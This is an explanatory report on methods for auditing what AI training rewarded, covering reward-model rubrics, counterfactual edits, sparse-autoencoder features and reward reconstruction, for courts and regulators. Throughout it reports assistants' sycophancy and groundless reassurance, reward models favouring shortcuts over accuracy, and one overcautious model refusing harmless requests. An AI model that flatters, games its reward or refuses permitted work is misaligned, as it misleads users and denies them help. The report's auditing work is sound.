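When the developer withholds its data, a public dataset can suggest what to look for, but it can't show what this developer's raters preferred. On refusals, for example, an expert who used LMArena would conclude that training rewarded compliance with harmful requests, while one who used HH-RLHF would conclude the reverse. It is better to ask the developer to run the analysis on its own data and disclose the named features, their changes in win rate and the two AUC scores. That would reveal no conversations or raters' names, although an independent expert should still inspect some of the pairs behind each feature's name.

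Even a perfect description of the right dataset would not show what the tuned model learned. OLMo 3, for example, became more sycophantic after tuning on preference data that seemed to discourage sycophancy. If an expert finds that raters favoured a behaviour, she has found a plausible cause of it. She would need further evidence, such as a model retrained on altered data, before telling a judge that the raters' choices produced it.

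## Explaining behaviour from the reward model

If a developer used a reward model, the reward model's scores are better evidence of what training rewarded than the raters' choices are, because the assistant learned from the scores. For example, an expert who suspects that the reward model marks down every mention of the environment can test this by having it score replies to people who asked about the environment.

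### Writing a rubric that predicts the scores

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI that needs only query access to the reward model. The method, ARGO, searches for a written rubric that makes a judging model choose between replies as the reward model does. A reviewer can then read the rubric. In symbols, ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average, over many pairs of replies, of

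KL( P_reward(A preferred to B), P_judge(A preferred to B, given the rubric) )

KL divergence, which also appears in the KL penalty, here measures how far the judging model's probability is from the reward model's. Suppose the reward model gives reply A a 73% chance of being better. If the judging model gives A 60% when it follows the rubric, the divergence is 0.04. If it gives A only 30%, the divergence is 0.39.

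The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a way of scoring them.
2. The judging model applies each rubric to a set of paired replies, and a program measures how closely the results match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writing model more likely to produce rubrics like the ones that matched well.
4. ARGO rewrites the writing model's instructions to include feedback on what worked and what didn't.

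Only the rubrics change between rounds, so the reward model needs to score each pair just once. A developer that limits the number of queries could still allow this.

OpenAI ran ARGO on two reward models. One had learned from people similar to ChatGPT's general users, the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The general users' rubric ranked relevance and concrete output, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described concrete output as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed preferences for accepting the user's premise and for confidently confirming what the user has hinted. The experts' rubric penalised invented details and false claims to have completed actions such as sending an email. It also ranked a short clarifying question above a half-guessed answer.

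A judge in the bank customer's case would recognise groundless reassurance in the general users' rubric. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on such a signal could amplify flattery like GPT-4o's. But they don't name any product that OpenAI tuned with either reward model, so the rubric can't be used to show what caused GPT-4o's flattery. The two groups also saw different prompts and replies, which may explain some of the contrast. Experts might agree with general users more often if both groups judged the same replies.

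OpenAI also tried ARGO on a reward model for web page design. The resulting rubric ranked content and appearance above whether the page worked. Consistent with this, the reward model scored a better-looking page with broken buttons higher than the other page in one pair. A reviewer can ask for a few examples like this to check any rubric claim that matters to the case.

### What the rubric leaves out

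ARGO's rubrics agreed with the general users' reward model on about 76% of new pairs. When OpenAI trained the rubrics on the users' own choices instead, the figure was about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths over noise in individual choices, which makes its preferences easier to put into words. It is unclear from the post whether the 64% measures agreement with the reward model or with the users. If it measures agreement with the reward model, part of the gap may exist because these rubrics were never trained to match it.

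Guessing would give 50%, so 76% is only about halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. In the remaining quarter of pairs, the judging model follows the rubric and picks the reply that the reward model scored lower. Some of these pairs may be near-ties. In others, the reward model may strongly favour something that the rubric doesn't mention. We can't tell from the overall figure how many pairs are of each kind.

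The rubric might omit exactly what a reviewer wants to know. If only a few of the pairs involve patients' relatives, the rubric could be wrong about all of them and still reach 76% agreement. ARGO also produces a single rubric for each domain, which Sodhi and colleagues concede can be too coarse when the tasks vary. The hospital board should therefore ask for the agreement rate on conversations like its own, and for the pairs with the largest disagreements. It should also ask for the agreement rate without the rubric, as with principles extracted from preference data.

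The percentage weights in a rubric are instructions to the judging model, not measurements of the reward model. Partway through the search on the experts' reward model, some rubrics gave task fulfilment a weight of 30%, accuracy 20% and safety 5%. A reviewer who saw only these rubrics might conclude that safety made up 5% of the reward. Later rubrics dropped most of the weights and agreed with the reward model more often.

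A rubric can also predict scores without including what determines them. If detailed replies in the data are usually accurate, a rubric that measures only detail will predict the scores of a reward model that responds only to accuracy. Testing which of the two affects the score requires changing a reply's level of detail while keeping its accuracy the same.

### Changing the reply and checking the score

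*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations with counterfactual edits in both directions. The test starts with two replies to the same prompt and a short statement of something the higher-scoring reply does more, such as showing its working. A language model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the statement names a real cause, adding the behaviour should raise the score and removing it should lower it.

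In one example, the user asks for v in 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The correct answer is −1. One reply works through the problem in steps, gets 24 and scores 4.81. The other gives 4 without any working and scores 2.39. Adding steps to the short reply raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long reply lowered its score by 3.59. For this pair at least, the reward model seems to have rewarded visible working even though the answer was wrong. A judge could follow this evidence without knowing machine learning.

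An edit can change more than the expert intended. Another user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring reply is muddled, at one point suggesting that cattle have wings. To test whether the reward model favours replies that answer directly, the language model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of this reply, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the new sentence also corrects the muddle, so the score may have risen because the reply became more accurate. The edit to the higher-scoring reply is more convincing because it kept the correct answer but moved it after the explanation, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

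He and colleagues used the test to compare three sources of explanations on three open reward models. The first was an older method, Contrastive Explanations, which uses a fixed list of attributes. The second was GPT-4o, which wrote its own statements without special training for the task. The third was a set of smaller models that the researchers trained as explainers, first on GPT-4o's statements and then with DPO, which favoured statements that had passed the test in both directions. The researchers tried each source on 300 new pairs, with three statements for each pair.

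| Source of the explanation | Passed in both directions | Predicted which reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanations | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| Trained explainers | 38–48% | 82–92% |

For the last column, a judging model read one statement and the two replies, but not their scores, and picked the reply that fitted the statement better. The prediction was correct if that reply had the higher score.

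The explainer that predicted best was right 92% of the time, but only 48% of its statements passed in both directions. A statement can predict well by describing any real difference between the replies, including one that the reward model ignores. Suppose the better reply is correct and has headings, while the worse one is wrong and has none. "It uses headings" is enough to pick the better reply, but adding headings to the wrong answer may not raise its score. If an expert tells a court that her explanation is "92% accurate", the judge should ask whether she only predicted scores or also edited the replies.

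Even the pass rates are generous, because any movement in the right direction counts as a pass. One statement passed partly because a score fell from 4.63 to 4.31. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of statements would pass in both directions by chance. An expert should therefore repeat the test with arbitrary edits of a similar size and report how often statements still pass.

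She should also read the edits. He et al. had two language models rate how well a sample of the edits changed only what they should. The average ratings were above 9 out of 10, but one of the two models had written the edits.

The researchers then tested whether the explanations could help repair a reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They collected statements that seemed to describe shortcuts, such as padding, more formal wording, or a firm "you should expect" in place of "you can expect". They then retrained the model on pairs in which the worse reply used one of these shortcuts. Its score on a test of resistance to such shortcuts rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so targeting the shortcuts added only about 2.5 points.

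A reviewer usually has a behaviour in mind already, so she doesn't need a trained explainer. For the hospital board, an expert could remove the endorsement of stopping dialysis from one reply, add it to another, and score both replies with the reward model before and after the edit. That takes four scores per conversation, or 1,200 for 300 conversations. If adding the endorsement nearly always raises the score and removing it nearly always lowers it, the expert can report that the reward model favoured endorsement. If the scores hardly move, this reward model is an unlikely cause, and the board should ask about the other signals and the supervised examples.

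### Scoring every one-word answer

Editing replies can test only the behaviours that someone has thought of. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for unexpected preferences. It used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, parts of words and symbols from which a model builds text. Reward models based on Meta's Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Google's Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000.

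Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. Variations of "love" scored near the top in one, and "freedom" scored at the top in the other. The lowest scores in one went to slurs and words such as "murderers", and in the other mostly to fragments of computer code. Each also gave a very low score to an ordinary word for a group of people, "blacks" in one and "homosexuals" in the other.

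Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with people's, using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Among more than 7,000 items, visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it about 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that the training data mentions such groups mostly in hateful replies that raters rejected, so the reward models learned to give the words themselves low scores. They couldn't confirm this because developers had documented the training data so poorly. The comparison is also imperfect because the website's visitors are not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words.

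Assistants rarely answer in one word, and a reward model may treat the same word differently in a full reply. The researchers searched for high- and low-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but there are far too many longer answers to score them all. A low score for a group's name is best treated as a reason to test further. An expert for the city's housing department could write pairs of full replies about a tenancy that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity, and compare their scores.

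The question's wording also matters. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the ranking did not simply reverse, because many tokens scored badly for both questions and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well for both. An expert who scans a reward model should therefore try several wordings before describing what it favours.

The scan also shows why a public reward model is a poor substitute for one that a developer won't share. All ten reward models were among the leading open models on a standard benchmark, but their rankings of the EloEverything items had an average correlation of only 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five of the models, and "Sports bra" ranked first in another.

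### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, called its base model. The developer replaces the part that predicts text with one that produces a score, then trains the whole model on preference data. The reward model can therefore keep some of what its base model learned, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

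They used psychologists' lists of words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Across 27 positive questions like the one about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based reward models ranked the achievement words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and ranked the relationship words lower. The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words before anyone had turned them into reward models.

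The split between the existing reward models could still have come from differences in their preference data, so the researchers trained new ones on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The new reward models differed in the same way. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

More data narrowed the difference between Llama and Gemma, which largely faded with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. This threshold may not hold elsewhere. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other researchers had a large gap even after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves abilities of the base model.

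Preference data alone therefore can't explain a reward model's scores. Suppose the companionship app's reward model scores replies that urge teenagers to be independent above those that urge them to talk to their families. An official might read every comparison and all the instructions to the raters without finding a reason, because the preference came from the base model. She should ask which base model the developer used. A judge should also hesitate to assume that the raters wanted such a preference or that the developer requested it.

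It is less clear how much these differences matter for a finished assistant. Christian and colleagues argue that the differences would carry over, because tuning favours the highest-scoring answers. Their argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from scores for single words and covers only a few kinds of value.

### Reading the weights

An expert with a copy of the reward model can examine its internal calculations as well as its scores. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents software that divides a score among the parts of the reward model. A reward model works in layers, each of which adds to a running list of numbers. At the end, it computes

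score = w · h + b

where h is the final list, w is a fixed list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. Since h is the sum of what all the parts added, the software can split the score into one contribution from each part.

The results have names like "mlp_L31", a part of the last layer. In one example, this part made the largest contribution, 5.60 points. A hospital board would learn nothing from that, and even an expert couldn't tell which feature of the reply earned the points.

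The breakdown is also a poor guide to causes. Nadaf tested this by replacing each part's activity with its activity for the other reply in the pair. In the same example, replacing mlp_L31's activity barely changed the score, while replacing that of a part in the first layer moved it by 30.31. Nadaf ran six tests, three on each of two open reward models. The ranking of parts by contribution did not predict their ranking by effect; the correlations averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. These figures are rough because each test used a single pair of replies. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to other parts being able to compensate for a change late in the calculation, whereas everything later depends on the early layers. He recommends using the breakdown only for exploration.

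The software can also look for named concepts. In one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the internal activity towards "agreement" steadily raised the score, but an expert could not responsibly tell a judge on this evidence that the reward model favours agreement. Pushing the activity towards "confidence" or "hedging" also raised the score. Those two are nearly opposites, so the three concepts as measured probably share something more general, such as being typical of a good reply. The same reward model also strongly penalised sycophancy in a separate test, though that test had only two pairs.

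### Features with names

Sparse autoencoders, which can reduce the differences between paired replies to a few nameable features, also work on the internal activity of a reward model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained one on reward models for safety and obtained 16,384 features. To find those that matter for safety, they compared how active each feature was in preferred and rejected replies:

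(preferred − rejected) / (preferred + rejected + C)

C is the average total activity of a feature, which keeps rare features from getting extreme results. If a feature's activity is 30 in preferred replies and 10 in rejected ones, and C is 20, the result is 20 / 60, or 0.33. GPT-4o then read passages that activated the top features, described what the passages had in common, and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5.

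Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 500 randomly chosen features with people's. The two matched for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. This supports GPT-4o's judgement of which features concern safety, but the reward model might still not use those features to compute a score. An experiment on the data addresses this better. The researchers picked the pairs in which the safety features most favoured the preferred reply, reversed the recorded choices and trained new reward models. These did much worse on safety, while their judgement of ordinary chat barely changed, so the features had evidently identified the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety.

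A layperson can misread the descriptions. GPT-4o described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature's result on the formula is 0.59, and a positive result means the feature is more active in the preferred replies. A board member might conclude that the reward model favours harmful content. More likely, the paper gives the size of the number without its sign, or the feature also responds to replies that mention harm in order to refuse. Seeing a few of the passages alongside the description would help her judge which explanation is right.

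Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, go further and build a reward model, SARM, whose score is a sum of features:

score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Each z is the strength of a feature in the reply, and each w is that feature's weight. In an ordinary reward model, later layers can compensate for a change to a feature. The researchers discard the layers after the autoencoder, so removing a feature with a strength of 200 and a weight of 0.0008 lowers the score by exactly 200 × 0.0008 = 0.16.

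An expert could show a judge a list of features, such as "calculations and programming" or "ethical considerations", with the points each added to the score. The points would be exact, but the names are GPT-4o's summaries of passages that activated the features. GPT-4o's description of the calculations feature also covers "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", which the short name hardly suggests. In the version with 8 billion parameters, up to 192 of 65,536 features can contribute to a single score. The expert has to omit most of them to keep the list readable for a judge, and the other party should be able to see which ones she left out.

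Zhang and colleagues report that changing the weights of some safety features shifted the scores of the targeted replies and had little effect on others. This shows that the features can control the score. It is weaker evidence that the features are named correctly, since editing a badly named feature would also change the scores of any replies that activate it.

A developer that has already tuned its assistant with an ordinary reward model can't use SARM to explain the reward model's scores. The developer could train a SARM on the same preference data, but the explanation would describe the SARM. The original reward model may have scored replies differently, particularly if it started from a different base model.

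An expert who has the weights can still use features to choose what to test. If a feature seems to respond to agreement with a patient's relatives, she can add such agreement to some replies, remove it from others and compare the scores. The hospital board can then judge the edited replies and their scores without learning what a feature is.

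## Reconstructing the reward by comparing the model before and after tuning

A developer may refuse to share its reward model or may have deleted it. Training with that reward made high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. An expert who can compare the tuned model with the reference model can still infer from these changes a reward that would explain them. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

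### From probabilities back to rewards

The KL penalty makes the calculation possible. With the penalty in place, training looks for the probabilities that give the highest average, for each prompt, of

score − β × log(tuned probability / reference probability)

Suppose training succeeds completely. Shifting a little probability from one reply to another can then no longer raise the average, because training would already have made that shift. Giving a reply slightly more probability adds its score, minus β × log(tuned probability / reference probability), minus a further β because the reply's own ratio goes up. The further β is the same for every reply, so if no shift can help, the rest must be the same for every reply too. Calling this shared value c gives

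reward = β × log(tuned probability / reference probability) + c

where c depends on the prompt but not on the reply.

Suppose the reference model gave replies A and B a probability of 0.10 each, and tuning raised A to 0.30 and lowered B to 0.05. A's probability tripled, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so A's reward is 1.10β + c. B's probability halved, so its reward is −0.69β + c. Subtracting B's reward from A's removes c and leaves 1.79β in A's favour. The expert did not need to see a reward model or any preference data to learn that training favoured A.

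A reply may contain hundreds of tokens, and any exact wording has a tiny probability. But a language model computes a probability for each token in turn, so the expert can add up the logarithms of these probabilities for the whole reply under each model, then subtract one total from the other.

### What the formula leaves open

The gap of 1.79β doesn't show how strongly the reward favoured A, because only the developer knows β. If β was 1, the gap was 1.79 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 86% chance that raters prefer A. If β was 0.1, the gap was 0.18 points and the chance is 54%, so raters were almost indifferent. The models' probabilities for A and B are the same in both cases. A reviewer can ask the developer for β, a single number that reveals little else.

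The prompt term c also stays unknown. If the developer had added 5 points to the score of every reply in conversations about dialysis, the assistant would behave exactly as it does now. The hospital board therefore can't learn whether replies about dialysis scored higher overall than replies about diet. But because c cancels when two replies in the same conversation are compared, the board can learn whether training favoured endorsing a relative's proposal more strongly in conversations about dialysis than in those about diet.

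The formula also gives only the total reward, so it can't show whether a flattering reply scored higher because user approval had too much weight or because the raters behind the primary signal also favoured flattery.

Finally, the expert learns only about the prompts and replies she tries. If the user is right in every conversation she tries, she still can't tell whether the model was rewarded for being correct or for agreeing with the user.

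Some of these gaps have been proved mathematically. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour, and began by describing all the rewards that would make a given behaviour optimal. These always include a reward of zero for everything, since any behaviour is then optimal. Comparing a tuned language model with its reference model rules out a zero reward if the two differ, because the penalty would otherwise have kept them identical. Language models are also simpler than robots in one respect. Sun and van der Schaar explain that the effect of each choice is known exactly, since the new text is the old text plus one token, so only the reward is unknown.

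*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit the evidence equally well, even with unlimited data. Suppose one developer rewards a bank's chatbot only for solving the customer's problem over a conversation of several turns. A second developer does the same but also adds 5 points whenever an angry customer becomes calm, subtracts 5 whenever a calm customer becomes angry, and subtracts 5 at the end if the customer is calm. The extra points always add up to 0 for a customer who starts out angry and −5 for one who starts out calm. The chatbot can't change either total, so both rewards favour the same behaviour, although the second seems to reward calming people down. The paper cites an earlier proof that additions of this kind, known as potential shaping, never change which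 behaviour is best.

Their paper also explains that such ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the evidence gives the same answer to the reviewer's question. The table applies this to the bank's chatbot, assuming that training came close to the maximum and scored each reply separately.

| Question | Can the two models' probabilities answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did training favour the reassuring reply over the cautious one? | Yes |
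| Did it favour reassurance more for worried customers than for calm ones? | Yes, by comparing the two gaps |
| How many points did each reply receive? | No, because β and c are unknown |
| Did the preference come from user approval or from paid raters? | No, because only the total is visible |

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a question can't be answered from the probabilities, it can't be answered from anything calculated from them. An expert who claims to have found the number of points with a cleverer algorithm must have added an assumption, and the other party should ask what it was.

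### Reconstructing the reward from samples

The formula needs probabilities from both models, and a developer may provide only their replies. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, describe a method that works from replies alone. For each prompt, they collect one reply from the tuned model and four from the reference model. They then train a scoring network to pick out the tuned model's reply, using

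P(reply i came from the tuned model) = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all the replies

If the tuned model writes a reply far more often than the reference model does, the reply's appearance is good evidence that it came from the tuned model. The network therefore does best when its scores follow the logarithm in the earlier formula. Suppose the tuned model wrote one of two replies, A and B, and the reference model wrote the other. If A came from the tuned model, the probability of seeing this pair is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030. If B did, it is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. The chance that A came from the tuned model is therefore 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.005), or 86%, and the network gives this figure only if it scores A 1.79 points above B.

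This gap is 1.79 rather than 1.79β because the paper's printed equation for the reward omits β, although the equation it is derived from includes it. The network therefore learns the reward divided by β, which is unknown. Its scores can rank replies to the same prompt, but they aren't on the developer's scale.

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models, reconstructed each reward from samples, and compared it with the original. They claim in the introduction that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every case, but their results table gives 0.81 to 0.89 for the ranking of replies and 0.86 to 0.91 for the scores. The reconstructed reward agreed with the original about which of two replies was better 84% to 88% of the time, so it was wrong for roughly one pair in seven.

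The researchers also retrained the reference model with the reconstructed reward and compared it with the originally tuned model. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the retrained model's replies 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. In a comparison of several methods, the average score under the true reward was 2.15 before tuning, 4.55 after the original tuning and 4.41 after retraining. By these measures, the reconstructed reward reproduced almost all of the change.

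The retrained model does worse when measured by KL divergence. Its distance from the originally tuned model was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the untuned model, so retraining closed only about half the gap. This estimate is uncertain because some of the paper's distances differ tenfold between its text and its tables. Even so, a model can earn nearly the same reward as another while writing noticeably different replies.

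Successful retraining shows that the reconstructed reward is enough to produce similar behaviour, but not that the developer used it. In the same comparison, DPO copied the tuned model even more closely, with a distance of 0.018, by treating the tuned model's replies as preferred to the reference model's. However, it produced no separate reward that an expert could examine.

A separate reward is useful because the expert can analyse it. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the score into features, then looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to examples of a known fault. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they found 22 such features, in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model, they penalised the suspect features and trained it again. The share of harmless requests it refused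 fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. This is better evidence than the features' names, because penalising the features changed the behaviour as predicted.

The researchers estimate that this step needs 100 to 500 examples of the fault. A reviewer with a specific complaint could supply them, but the method won't reveal a fault that nobody suspects. The reconstruction itself needs many more replies. The correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of replies and levelled off at 0.89 with about 50,000, so the 300 conversations that would suffice for simpler tests are far too few.

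### Several rewards that fit equally well

Earlier experiments on toxic language show how different reconstructed rewards can be. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then searched for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin, penalizing pairs ranked in the wrong order more heavily. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy.

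That accuracy is slightly higher than the true reward's own, which is a poor sign for a reconstruction because it should reproduce the original's mistakes too. The researchers also knew that the hidden reward concerned toxicity and trained on 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences. An expert investigating an unexplained habit wouldn't know which sentences to put in each group.

Training produced 60 versions of the recovered reward for the smaller model. Eight of them classified text about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some gave toxic text large negative scores, while others gave non-toxic text large positive ones. Since adding a constant to every score changes nothing, the difference may lie only in where the zero is. If so, the scores wouldn't support a lawyer's argument that the developer punished rudeness rather than rewarded politeness, or the reverse.

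Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards for retraining. In one test, the larger model's toxicity rate was 23.7% before any reward-based tuning, 22.2% after the original tuning and 22.3% after tuning with the recovered reward. The original tuning had barely changed the rate, so there was little to reproduce. The smaller model is a better test because its rate fell further, from 12.4% to 6.7% with the original tuning and 6.2% with the recovered reward. When the smaller model's original tuning had gone badly, the recovered reward did no better than guessing. So if an expert fails to recover a reward, the model may have learned little from it.

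*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of possible rewards instead of a single one. Each possible reward is a weighted sum of numbers that describe a reply. The researchers start by assuming that each weight could be positive or negative. They then compare replies from the tuned and untuned models and treat weights that explain the differences as more plausible. They report an average and a spread for each weight. A wide spread means that the evidence fits very different rewards.

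The spread of candidate rewards shrank with each of the five rounds of evidence. After one round, a model retrained on the average reward avoided toxic words by wandering off topic, repeating itself and stopping abruptly. With the rewards from later rounds, the model stayed on topic and its toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true reward. An expert who had stopped after the first round could have given a court a reward that ranked many replies correctly but described the training badly.

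The spread was also wider for text unlike the training examples, with a correlation of 0.989. A wide spread would be a valuable warning to a reviewer that a reply is unlike those examples. But part of the correlation comes from using a weighted sum, in which both the spread and the distance from the training examples grow as the numbers describing a reply become more extreme.

A narrow range can still be wrong. Bou and colleagues fix the scale of the reward in advance and assume a weighted sum, and the range doesn't account for possible errors in these choices. Their reward also depends only on the reply, not the prompt, so it could reward polite words but not agreement with a user's mistake.

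### Inferring trade-offs from a model's answers

When the reference model is unavailable, an expert can still estimate how the tuned model balances competing goals. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that psychologists developed to explain polite speech. In one scenario, someone asks a friend how a cake tasted, and the friend privately gives it one star out of five. The language model picks what the friend would say from eight phrases, four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to choose something indirect, such as "not amazing".

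The formula gives each phrase a total value:

value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

The impression term measures how well the phrase makes the speaker seem honest, kind, or whatever mixture of the two the speaker wants. Phrases with a higher value are more probable, and a program finds the weights that best explain the model's choices over many scenarios. The method needs only multiple-choice answers, so Murthy and colleagues could apply it to closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When they instructed these models to make people feel good, the models put less weight on information and more on appearing kind. The researchers suggest that this pattern may be typical of sycophancy.

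A board could easily understand a statement like "the assistant gave more weight to seeming kind than to being informative". But these weights describe the model's choices and may differ considerably from the weights in its reward. For example, a kindness weight of 0.4 doesn't mean that user approval made up 40% of the training signal.

To see what training contributed, the researchers repeated the test at intervals while tuning open models, using all eight combinations of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and tuning on HH-RLHF produced a higher kindness weight than tuning on a dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset. A closed assistant with a high kindness weight may therefore have had it before anyone rewarded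 it. The method also covers only one social situation and three goals that the researchers chose in advance, so it can't detect a fourth goal, such as prolonging the conversation.

### How well this transfers to real products

All the reconstruction experiments used rewards the researchers already knew, which is the only way to check a reconstruction. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, and each learned from a single reward model or classifier. Commercial assistants are often larger, and their developers may combine checkers, rubrics, judges and user feedback. None of these papers shows that a reconstruction remains accurate under those conditions.

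The formula also assumes that training reached the maximum, but developers often stop earlier. Suppose A would eventually have risen to 0.30 and B fallen to 0.05, but training stopped with A at 0.20 and B at 0.07. The formula would then give a gap of 1.05β instead of 1.79β. Rare replies are a greater problem. If the companionship app's model almost never told teenagers to log off, the reward model rarely scored such a reply during training. A change in that reply's probability may be a side effect of what training did to other replies, and is weak evidence of how the reward model would have scored it.

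Even a perfect calculation gives an "as if" reward, one that would have produced the observed change. Tuning made OLMo 3 give in to objections more often, so the formula would yield a reward that favours giving in. This reward correctly describes the effect of the tuning, even though OLMo 3's developers hadn't preferred replies for giving in.

Getting access to the reference model is usually the biggest obstacle, because developers of closed products seldom release it. A public "base" model may come from before the supervised stage, in which case the difference between it and the finished assistant would also include the effects of the supervised examples.

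For a specific question, though, the developer can provide the numbers without releasing either model. The hospital board's expert could send the same paired replies she would use to test a reward model, with and without the endorsement of stopping dialysis. For 300 conversations, the developer would return 1,200 numbers, the logarithm of each reply's probability under the model before tuning and the model after. If the endorsing reply became more likely relative to the other in nearly every conversation, the expert could report that the reward-based stage pushed the assistant towards endorsement. She should try several wordings of each reply, because tuning may have favoured a phrase in the endorsement rather than the endorsement itself.

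### Comparing two public versions

If the developer refuses even that, an expert can compare two successive public versions of the product. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, the formula works for any pair of models. It treats the later model as if someone had tuned it from the earlier one. (Their β is the inverse of the usual one, so the β in their printed formula for the reward should be 1/β.) The resulting reward describes the update between the two versions and leaves out anything that earlier training had already rewarded.

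They applied the formula to Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 and again asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama scored "Freedom" highest and ranked "Love" second from last, above only a formatting symbol. Nobody tuned Gemma into Llama, so finding a reward with this formula is no evidence that a developer used one.

Raw logarithms can also draw attention to text that neither model would realistically write. If a nonsense word goes from a probability of one in a trillion to one in a billion, its logarithm rises by 6.9, compared with 1.10 for reply A. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the change in the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

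weighted score = ½ × (old + new) × (log new − log old)

Reply A then scores 0.22, B scores −0.05 and the nonsense word scores almost nothing. To check the method, they trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted score identified those words better than the alternatives they tried. However, the weighting also gives low scores to rare but serious behaviour. A dangerous reply that rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 scores only 0.002, so a regulator concerned about such replies should also look at the unweighted change.

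An outsider who can get replies from the two versions, but not their probabilities, can count the replies instead. Suppose she had shown the late March and late April versions of GPT-4o the same flawed business plans many times, and the share of flattering replies had risen from 20% to 50%. Flattering replies would have become 2.5 times as common, while other replies would have fallen from 80% to 50%, or 0.625 times as common. The estimated reward gap is β log(2.5 / 0.625), or about 1.39β, in favour of flattery. This is only a rough average because it treats all flattering replies as one group, but it needs far fewer replies than training a scoring network.

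These figures are invented. A real result like this would have supported the claim that the April update favoured flattery, but it would not have shown which signal was responsible. The expert would also have needed to use the same system prompt for both versions.

She would also have had to act quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the April version within days, and anyone who had not saved its replies by then had nothing to compare. A regulator that expects complaints about a product could run a fixed set of prompts on each new version the day it comes out and save the replies.

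## Questioning the tuned model and reading its internals

Reviewers often have only the current version of a product and no earlier one to compare it with. They can still run experiments on it and ask it about itself. An expert with a copy of the weights can also examine the model's internal activity.

### Changing one thing in the prompt

In a controlled prompt experiment, an expert sends the model two versions of a prompt that differ in one respect and compares the replies. Suppose the judge in the bank case wants to know what triggers the chatbot's groundless reassurance. The expert writes a message from a customer asking whether she can reverse a transfer, and a second version in which she adds that she is frightened, keeping the system prompt and everything else the same. Replies vary from run to run, so the expert sends each version many times. Someone who doesn't know which version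 produced which reply then counts the reassurances.

If the chatbot promises a reversal in 70 of 100 replies to the frightened customer and 30 of 100 to the calm one (invented figures), the expert has found a tendency and one of its triggers. She should also try adding something that shouldn't matter, such as a remark about the weather. If that raises the count too, the customer's fear may not be the cause.

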